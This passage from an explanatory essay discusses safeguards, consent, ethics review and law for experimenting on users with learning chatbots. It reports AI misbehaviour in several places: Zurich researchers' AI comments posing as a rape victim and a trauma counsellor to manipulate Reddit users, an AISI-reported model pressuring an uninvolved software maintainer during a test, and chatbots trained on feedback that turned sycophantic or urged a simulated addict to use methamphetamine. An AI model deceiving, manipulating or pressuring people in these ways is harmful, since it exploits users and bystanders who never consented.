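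These alarms track message counts and software faults, so they wouldn't detect that someone was in distress. The coin toss is a reasonable fallback only because every prompt is a harmless message about toothbrushing. A chatbot couldn't safely choose its replies at random if its learning system failed.

### When to stop

Trials of medicines usually have a *stopping rule*, which states in advance what counts as harm, when someone will check for it, and how much of it ends the trial. Trella and colleagues note that clinical trials also have safety monitoring boards. Ideally, the people who apply the rule have nothing to gain from a launch.

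In a hypothetical example, 1% of users suffer a particular harm with the old version of a chatbot. The company gives the new version to 100 people at a time and follows up with each of them.

| People so far | Expected harmed at the old rate | Pause if harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 or more |
| 200 | 2 | 6 or more |
| 300 | 3 | 8 or more |

If the new version is no worse than the old one, the chance of a needless pause at any of the three checks is below 5%. If it raises the rate of harm to 5%, the chance of a pause is 74% after the first 100 people and at least 93% by 200. About five people in the first batch would be harmed, compared with about 500 if the company had started with 10,000 people.

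The same rule would catch a doubling of the rate only about one time in three. A lower threshold would catch it more often but would also cause more needless pauses. The next batch also has to wait until slow harms have had time to appear. The trial should pause after even a single death or suicide attempt until someone independent has investigated it.

### What a commercial product could copy

A Google trial shows that a company can experiment in a consumer product with many of these limits in place. The trial, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users who had agreed to take part without payment. A review board had approved it. Three of the four groups got one dismissible message a day, drawn from about 155 that behavioural experts had written or checked. For one of these groups, a learning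 system chose the theme and timing of the messages. The researchers retrained the system weekly and tested each new version on held-out data before using it.

After two months, that group walked about 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages. It also walked 147 more than people who got random messages, but that difference could be due to chance. The messages don't seem to have driven people away, since formal withdrawals were most common in the group that got none. But the analysis covered only the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had enough data, so it is weaker evidence about those who lost interest.

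Other products could start with testers who opt in, then release a new version in stages. A larger stage lets the company rule out lower rates of harm. If nobody among 300 people comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000 people without harm, it could still be as high as 0.1%, which is 100,000 people in a product with 100 million users. A stage should therefore end when enough people have had the new version for long enough, not on a date chosen for marketing reasons.

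Caps on exposure should apply to a person's total across all experiments. Otherwise, a user in twenty experiments at once may get twenty mild irritations, each within its own experiment's limit. The cap could cover random trials per week, messages per day, and the length of a session in which the system is trying something new.

People in a crisis should be kept out of random trials, much as HeartSteps sends nothing to people who are driving. A chatbot has to answer, though, so it needs a fixed version for these conversations, one that clinicians have tested and that doesn't learn from ratings. That version could also be the fallback when the stopping rule ends a trial. A company should test the fallback as thoroughly as the new version, since OpenAI's previous model was sycophantic too. Williams and colleagues found that filtering the training data is no substitute.

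### What these limits cost

These limits slow learning. With a 5% permitted loss, trying a worthless message 1,000 times would take 20,000 interactions. If only a tenth of users opt in, collecting the same data takes ten times as long, and everyone else waits longer for improvements that may include safer replies.

Volunteers also differ from other users. In the Fitbit trial, 86% of the people analysed were women, so the system learned mostly what gets women to walk. A policy learned from all participants together will fit the majority best, and people who never take part have no influence on it.

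Excluding people in crisis has the same effect. The chatbot would keep getting better at planning holidays, while its replies to people in despair would stay as clinicians first approved them. A company could reduce this gap by recording how the excluded people fare, without experimenting on them, and by having clinicians revise the fixed replies. Clinicians could also compare replies in separate studies with patients who consent and have a therapist on hand. Those studies would be small and slow, and a company could avoid paying for them by only excluding people.

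## Consent, ethics review and the law

People volunteered for Google's Fitbit trial, and a review board approved it. Most product experiments have neither safeguard, and the law seldom requires either. People were angry, mostly about consent, when they learned of four experiments run by Facebook, OkCupid, Koko and the University of Zurich.

### Facebook's missing posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether seeing fewer emotional posts would change what they wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user's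 feed loaded, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the positive share rose by 0.06 points and the negative share fell by 0.07 points. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. Nobody asked the users how they felt, so the experiment shows a change in what they wrote but only suggests a change in mood.

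The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, has an institutional review board that checks research on people. The board decided that the experiment was outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. After the outcry, the journal's editor let the paper stand but warned in an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

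### OkCupid's false scores

A few weeks later, Rudder (2014), a founder of the dating site OkCupid, responded to the criticism of Facebook by describing his own site's experiments in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*. He wrote that OkCupid had told pairs of users with a compatibility score of 30% that their score was 90%. These pairs sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. The site also told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. Rudder gave no sample size. Fortune (2014) reported that the false scores made no difference to whether people got along, but Rudder wrote that they did.

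OkCupid tested whether its scores predicted compatibility or just persuaded people that they were compatible. Its users also had reason to care about the answer. Dalton (2014) defended the test in *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea*, but noted that many users felt like lab rats.

Afterwards OkCupid told the users their correct scores, but this could not undo all the effects of the lie. Someone who had ignored a good match because of a false low score might find that the other person had since met somebody else. One reader commented that they could no longer tell whether to trust any score on the site.

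### Koko's drafted sympathy

Koko is a service where people ask each other for emotional support. In October 2022, it let helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject them. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Users rated the AI-drafted messages higher than ones that people wrote alone, and response times halved. A system that learned from the ratings would have sent more of the AI-drafted messages, but Koko stopped after a few days because they "felt kind of sterile" to its own team.

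The argument over consent started when Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, tweeted that the support stopped working once "people" learned that a machine had helped to write it. Many readers concluded that users had not known. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* also describes the test as taking place without users' explicit knowledge or consent. Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said Koko explained the bot when users joined and that each message carried a note about it.

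No ethics board reviewed Koko's test, and no review was required. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, notes that Morris believed the test was exempt from informed consent requirements, while critics thought mental health was too sensitive for such an exemption. If Morris's account is right, Koko was more open with its users than Facebook or OkCupid. But putting a note on a message is not the same as giving users a choice, since someone in distress who doesn't want a machine's help may have nowhere else to turn.

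### The University of Zurich on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people invite others to argue against their opinions and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments there without telling its users, its moderators or Reddit. They used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters, though a delta doesn't show whether the change of view lasted.

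Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Another AI model read users' posting histories to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the comments could appeal to them personally. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

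A university ethics committee had seen the plan and given non-binding advice that the researchers should justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The researchers later apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm.

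The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025. The university at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were debating humans. Asking each participant for consent would not fully solve this problem, because the loss of trust also affects members who never encountered one of the bots.

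### A bystander in a software test

A person can also be drawn into a test without being its subject. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October 2026 that, during a test in July, an AI model put pressure on a real software maintainer who had no part in the evaluation. The institute was measuring what the model could do, not running a learning trial or studying the maintainer's reactions. The maintainer had not consented, and nobody could have asked beforehand because the contact was unplanned. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute worked with the software platform to notify the users concerned. When a system can contact anyone on the internet, limiting what it can reach protects bystanders better than consent forms do.

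### When researchers may skip consent

Ethics committees do sometimes approve studies without consent. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) is an interview with Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, who sets out what she would check:

1. The study carries only the sort of risk people face in daily life.
2. No other scientific method could answer the question.
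3. The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
4. The researchers tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it. Hurst compares the Reddit moderators to a school's administration, which researchers would ask before approaching the pupils.

The table applies some of these conditions to the four experiments. Its judgements about risk are rough because none of the experiments measured harm to individuals.

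| Experiment | Only everyday risk? | Had to hide the details? | Told people afterwards? | Outside approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | For most users, probably | Probably | Only by publishing | No |
| OkCupid | Probably | Yes | Yes | None mentioned |
| Koko | No, users were seeking help | No | Says it told them beforehand | No |
| Zurich | No, given the false trauma stories | Partly | Through the moderators | Non-binding advice, partly ignored |

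In a case like Zurich, researchers can get general consent and hide only the details, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week persuasion study. Forewarned volunteers may be harder to persuade, but that is a much smaller loss to science than having no study.

### The case for testing without asking

Critics want informed consent and independent review for experiments on users. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that AI companies constantly experiment on people without the checks that medicine adopted after its scandals. She calls generative AI an extreme case because its makers released it into schools and courts with no formal process for considering the harm beforehand.

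Defenders reply that companies also impose untested changes on people without measuring the results. Suppose a hospital could print safety steps on doctors' badges or on posters. Few people would object if it chose either one for every ward, but many object if it tries badges in half the wards and posters in the others, even though the comparison would show which saves more patients. Singal asks why it would be acceptable to impose a policy on everyone but not on half of them. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, goes further, arguing that organisations with captive audiences, such as hospitals and businesses, often have an ethical duty to experiment.

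In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine subject areas, Meyer and colleagues found that people often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies but disapproved of a randomised comparison of the two. Bownds (2019) reproduces their summary in *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them*.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed Meyer's analysis. They argued that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy it tests. Suppose 20% of people object to badges and a different 20% object to posters. Each policy alone has 20% against it, but an experiment that includes both gives 40% something to object to, even if nobody minds experiments as such. After correcting for this problem, they tested seven of Meyer's nine scenarios and found no special dislike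 of experiments.

*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports studies that asked each person about two policies and an experiment comparing them. Some people objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. This aversion to experiments therefore seems to be real, though comparing averages across different people can exaggerate it.

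This is a good defence of most A/B tests, which compare two versions that a company could reasonably launch. It also explains why a rule requiring consent for every test would be a mistake. A user who took part in 100 tests a year would see a consent request every three or four days, and most people would soon agree without reading.

### Experiments this defence doesn't cover

The defence assumes that the company could fairly have given either version to everyone. OkCupid could not fairly have given all its users false scores, since its purpose is to give them accurate ones. The Zurich researchers also could not have defended filling Reddit with posts from invented rape victims. A useful check is whether a company would be willing to launch each version to everyone and describe it publicly.

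An experiment that fails this check isn't necessarily wrong. Google hid part of its video catalogue from some users, though it had no wish to hide it from everyone. To defend that experiment, Google would need to argue that the knowledge gained justified the small loss to each user. Hurst would put that judgement to an ethics committee, because a company that wants the results is badly placed to decide alone.

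The defence also depends on what would have happened without the trial. Suppose a change would seriously harm one user in a thousand, and the company has 100 million users. If the company would otherwise have launched the change to everyone untested, a trial on 1% of users harms 1,000 people and could spare 99,000. If it would never have launched the change, the trial harms 1,000 people who would otherwise have been unharmed. The second case usually applies to experiments with versions designed to make people worse off.

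A version that is harmless on average may still harm vulnerable users. The only entry condition mentioned in Facebook's paper is that people used the site in English, so the experiment presumably included people who were depressed. Its tiny average effects don't show that hiding friends' happy posts was harmless to them. Koko's users were vulnerable almost by definition. Gizmodo quotes the psychiatrist John Torous, who thinks that anyone trying unproven technology on such people should "overly disclose" what they are doing.

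The defence is weakest for systems that invent new versions after the experiment is approved. In a hospital's trial, the badges and posters stay the same throughout. But a language model that writes an app's reminders and learns from the responses may start with two approved messages and be sending guilt-inducing ones a month later. Participants in Meyer's studies did not approve those later messages, which nobody had yet thought of.

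Prior ethics review would struggle to anticipate what a learning system will do. Hurst said she might not have foreseen that the Zurich AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. The researchers checked each comment themselves but didn't stop these impersonations, probably because they also wanted the results.

A review board could instead approve a range of behaviour. For the reminders app, it might allow changes in timing and tone, forbid false claims and appeals to guilt, exclude people in crisis, and have someone outside the company read a random sample of messages each week. If the messages moved outside that range, the trial would stop until the board reviewed it again. This is closer to the continuous monitoring in the Oralytics trial than to a single approval. The board would also need measures of how people are doing, to catch harm that builds up over many individually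 acceptable messages.

### What the law covers

Most laws that could apply to such experiments were written for something else, such as university research, personal data or finished products. The table shows their status as of December 2026.

| Law | Covers the trial? | Covers the finished product? |
|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | Mainly if it is federally supported research | No |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Yes, if significant harm is reasonably likely | Yes, on the same condition |
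| EU AI Act's rules on real-world testing | Only for high-risk systems before launch | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Barely | Yes, for online platforms |
| EU data protection law | Yes, as a use of personal data | Yes, in the same way |
| DETOUR Act (proposed) | Yes, on very large services | Partly |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Only by setting minimum rules for every version | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, if it deceives or substantially injures consumers | Yes, on the same condition |

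A guilt-inducing reminder from an ordinary app would probably escape nearly all of them, both as a trial and as a finished product.

#### The Common Rule

The US regulations known as the Common Rule require informed consent and IRB approval for research on people when a federal agency conducts or supports it. As Verma pointed out, Facebook was a private company and had no obligation to follow the rule.

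Apart from its funding limit, the federal rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to *generalizable knowledge*. A company that compares two reminder schedules to improve its own app isn't trying to produce such knowledge. Maryland extends the federal requirements to research on people regardless of who pays for it, but the same definition leaves out most product tests. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of medical devices, including privately funded ones. Those rules cover a chatbot only if it counts as a device, for example because its maker sells it to treat depression.

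Where the Common Rule does apply, a board can waive consent on conditions much like Hurst's. One is that the study involves no more than *minimal risk*, which the rule measures against the risks of daily life. That standard becomes weaker as daily life becomes riskier. If every popular app flatters its users and makes them anxious about missing a day, an experiment that does the same exposes people to no more than everyday risk.

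The definition of research also gives companies a reason to keep their experiments secret, because publishing the results invites comparison with university research. Facebook, OkCupid and Koko all came under attack after describing their own experiments. Morris, Koko's co-founder, told Gizmodo that he "shouldn't have tried discussing it on Twitter". Other companies may well have decided to keep quiet too, which would leave outsiders knowing less about what such experiments do to people.

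Academic practice is uneven too. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 count that found only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review or anything similar. Studies that only read public posts need less scrutiny than experiments that reply to them, but someone has to decide which kind each project is.

#### The EU AI Act

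Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
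4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers the use of a system as well as its sale, so experiments on live users have no general exemption. It applies even if the company doesn't intend the harm. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is how Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned them. The chatbot that encouraged a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine would be a strong candidate for the ban if it did this to real people.

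The threshold of significant harm also excludes many other cases. Manipulating someone into skipping a weekend trip, for example, probably doesn't cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so the Act could cover months of messages that make someone dependent. A regulator would still have to show that the messages changed the person's decisions. The best evidence would often be the company's own A/B test, though that measures only an average effect. A company that never ran any comparison would have less evidence to hand over.

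The Act has much stricter rules for trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and influencing elections. Outside special regulatory test programmes, the company must generally get participants' informed consent and an authority's approval of its plan. Participants can leave at any time, vulnerable people need extra protection, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an exploring system must be able to return to its starting state.

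These rules would suit companion chatbots, but these chatbots usually aren't on the high-risk list. The rules also concern testing before launch, whereas a product that retrains on its users experiments mostly after launch. The Act separately requires AI systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. That would rule out hidden bots in commercial products, though a disclosed bot could still mislead users about other things.

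#### EU platform and data law

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks to people's mental wellbeing every year, and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design, including endless scrolling, push notifications and its personalised recommender.

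That case concerns the finished product. A two-week test of a new notification on 1% of users probably wouldn't count as a feature with a critical effect, so a platform could run thousands of small tests between annual assessments. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time may also fall outside the Act's main categories, which fit services that spread content among users.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies more directly to trials because nearly all of them use personal data. A company doesn't always need consent. It can often rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, although users can then object. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health and political opinions, including when a company infers these from somebody's behaviour. They would therefore make it hard to list the vulnerable users needed for a smaller, more sensitive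 safety test, and equally hard to list gameable users in order to exploit them.

The Reddit case raised questions under Swiss data protection law. Swissinfo reports that the official responsible for data protection was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users and first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individual researchers. A study that posted the same false stories without profiling anyone would have raised fewer questions under data law, though it would have deceived readers just as badly.

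#### The DETOUR Act

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which US senators first introduced in 2019, is the proposal that deals most directly with product experiments. Congress has never passed it. The original bill would have forbidden services with more than 100 million users a month from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without informed consent. It would also have required these companies to have an independent review board and to tell users at least every 90 days about any experiments meant to increase engagement.

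The bill would have covered Facebook's experiment, but not those of smaller services such as Koko. Its definition of a behavioural experiment also included many ordinary A/B tests, so users would have received a stream of consent requests, which people learn to ignore. A narrower law could require consent only where a test deceives people, aims to change their emotions or targets a weakness, and require public reporting of other tests. The bill would also have banned interface designs that undermine users' ability to choose, including in finished products.

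#### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026 with similar requirements. It adds protections for children, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

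Every version of a chatbot has to meet these standards, so a company can't switch off its suicide-prevention procedure for a test group. But neither law requires consent to a trial or limits what a company may do to keep an adult talking. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. Legislators removed that provision, which came closest to covering the tactics a learning system might discover by itself.

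Illinois has restricted AI therapy since August 2025 and generally requires a licensed professional to be responsible for it. But the law exempts peer support, so it might not have stopped Koko's experiment.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair business practices, whether in a test or in the finished product. Deception means misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. OkCupid's false compatibility scores look like a plausible case of deception, since the site promised to measure compatibility.

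A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. People can't easily avoid an experiment they don't know about, but substantial injury is harder to show. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small loss to many people can be enough, but emotional harm ordinarily isn't. A price test that costs a million shoppers 80 cents each may therefore be easier to challenge than one that makes a million people anxious. The EU's ban on manipulation may have the opposite effect, because it recognises serious psychological harm but doesn't clearly cover many small losses.

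In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after launch. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, so it isn't accusing the companies of breaking the law. But it can use the orders to make them hand over internal results they would never have published, including evidence of which chatbot versions harmed users.
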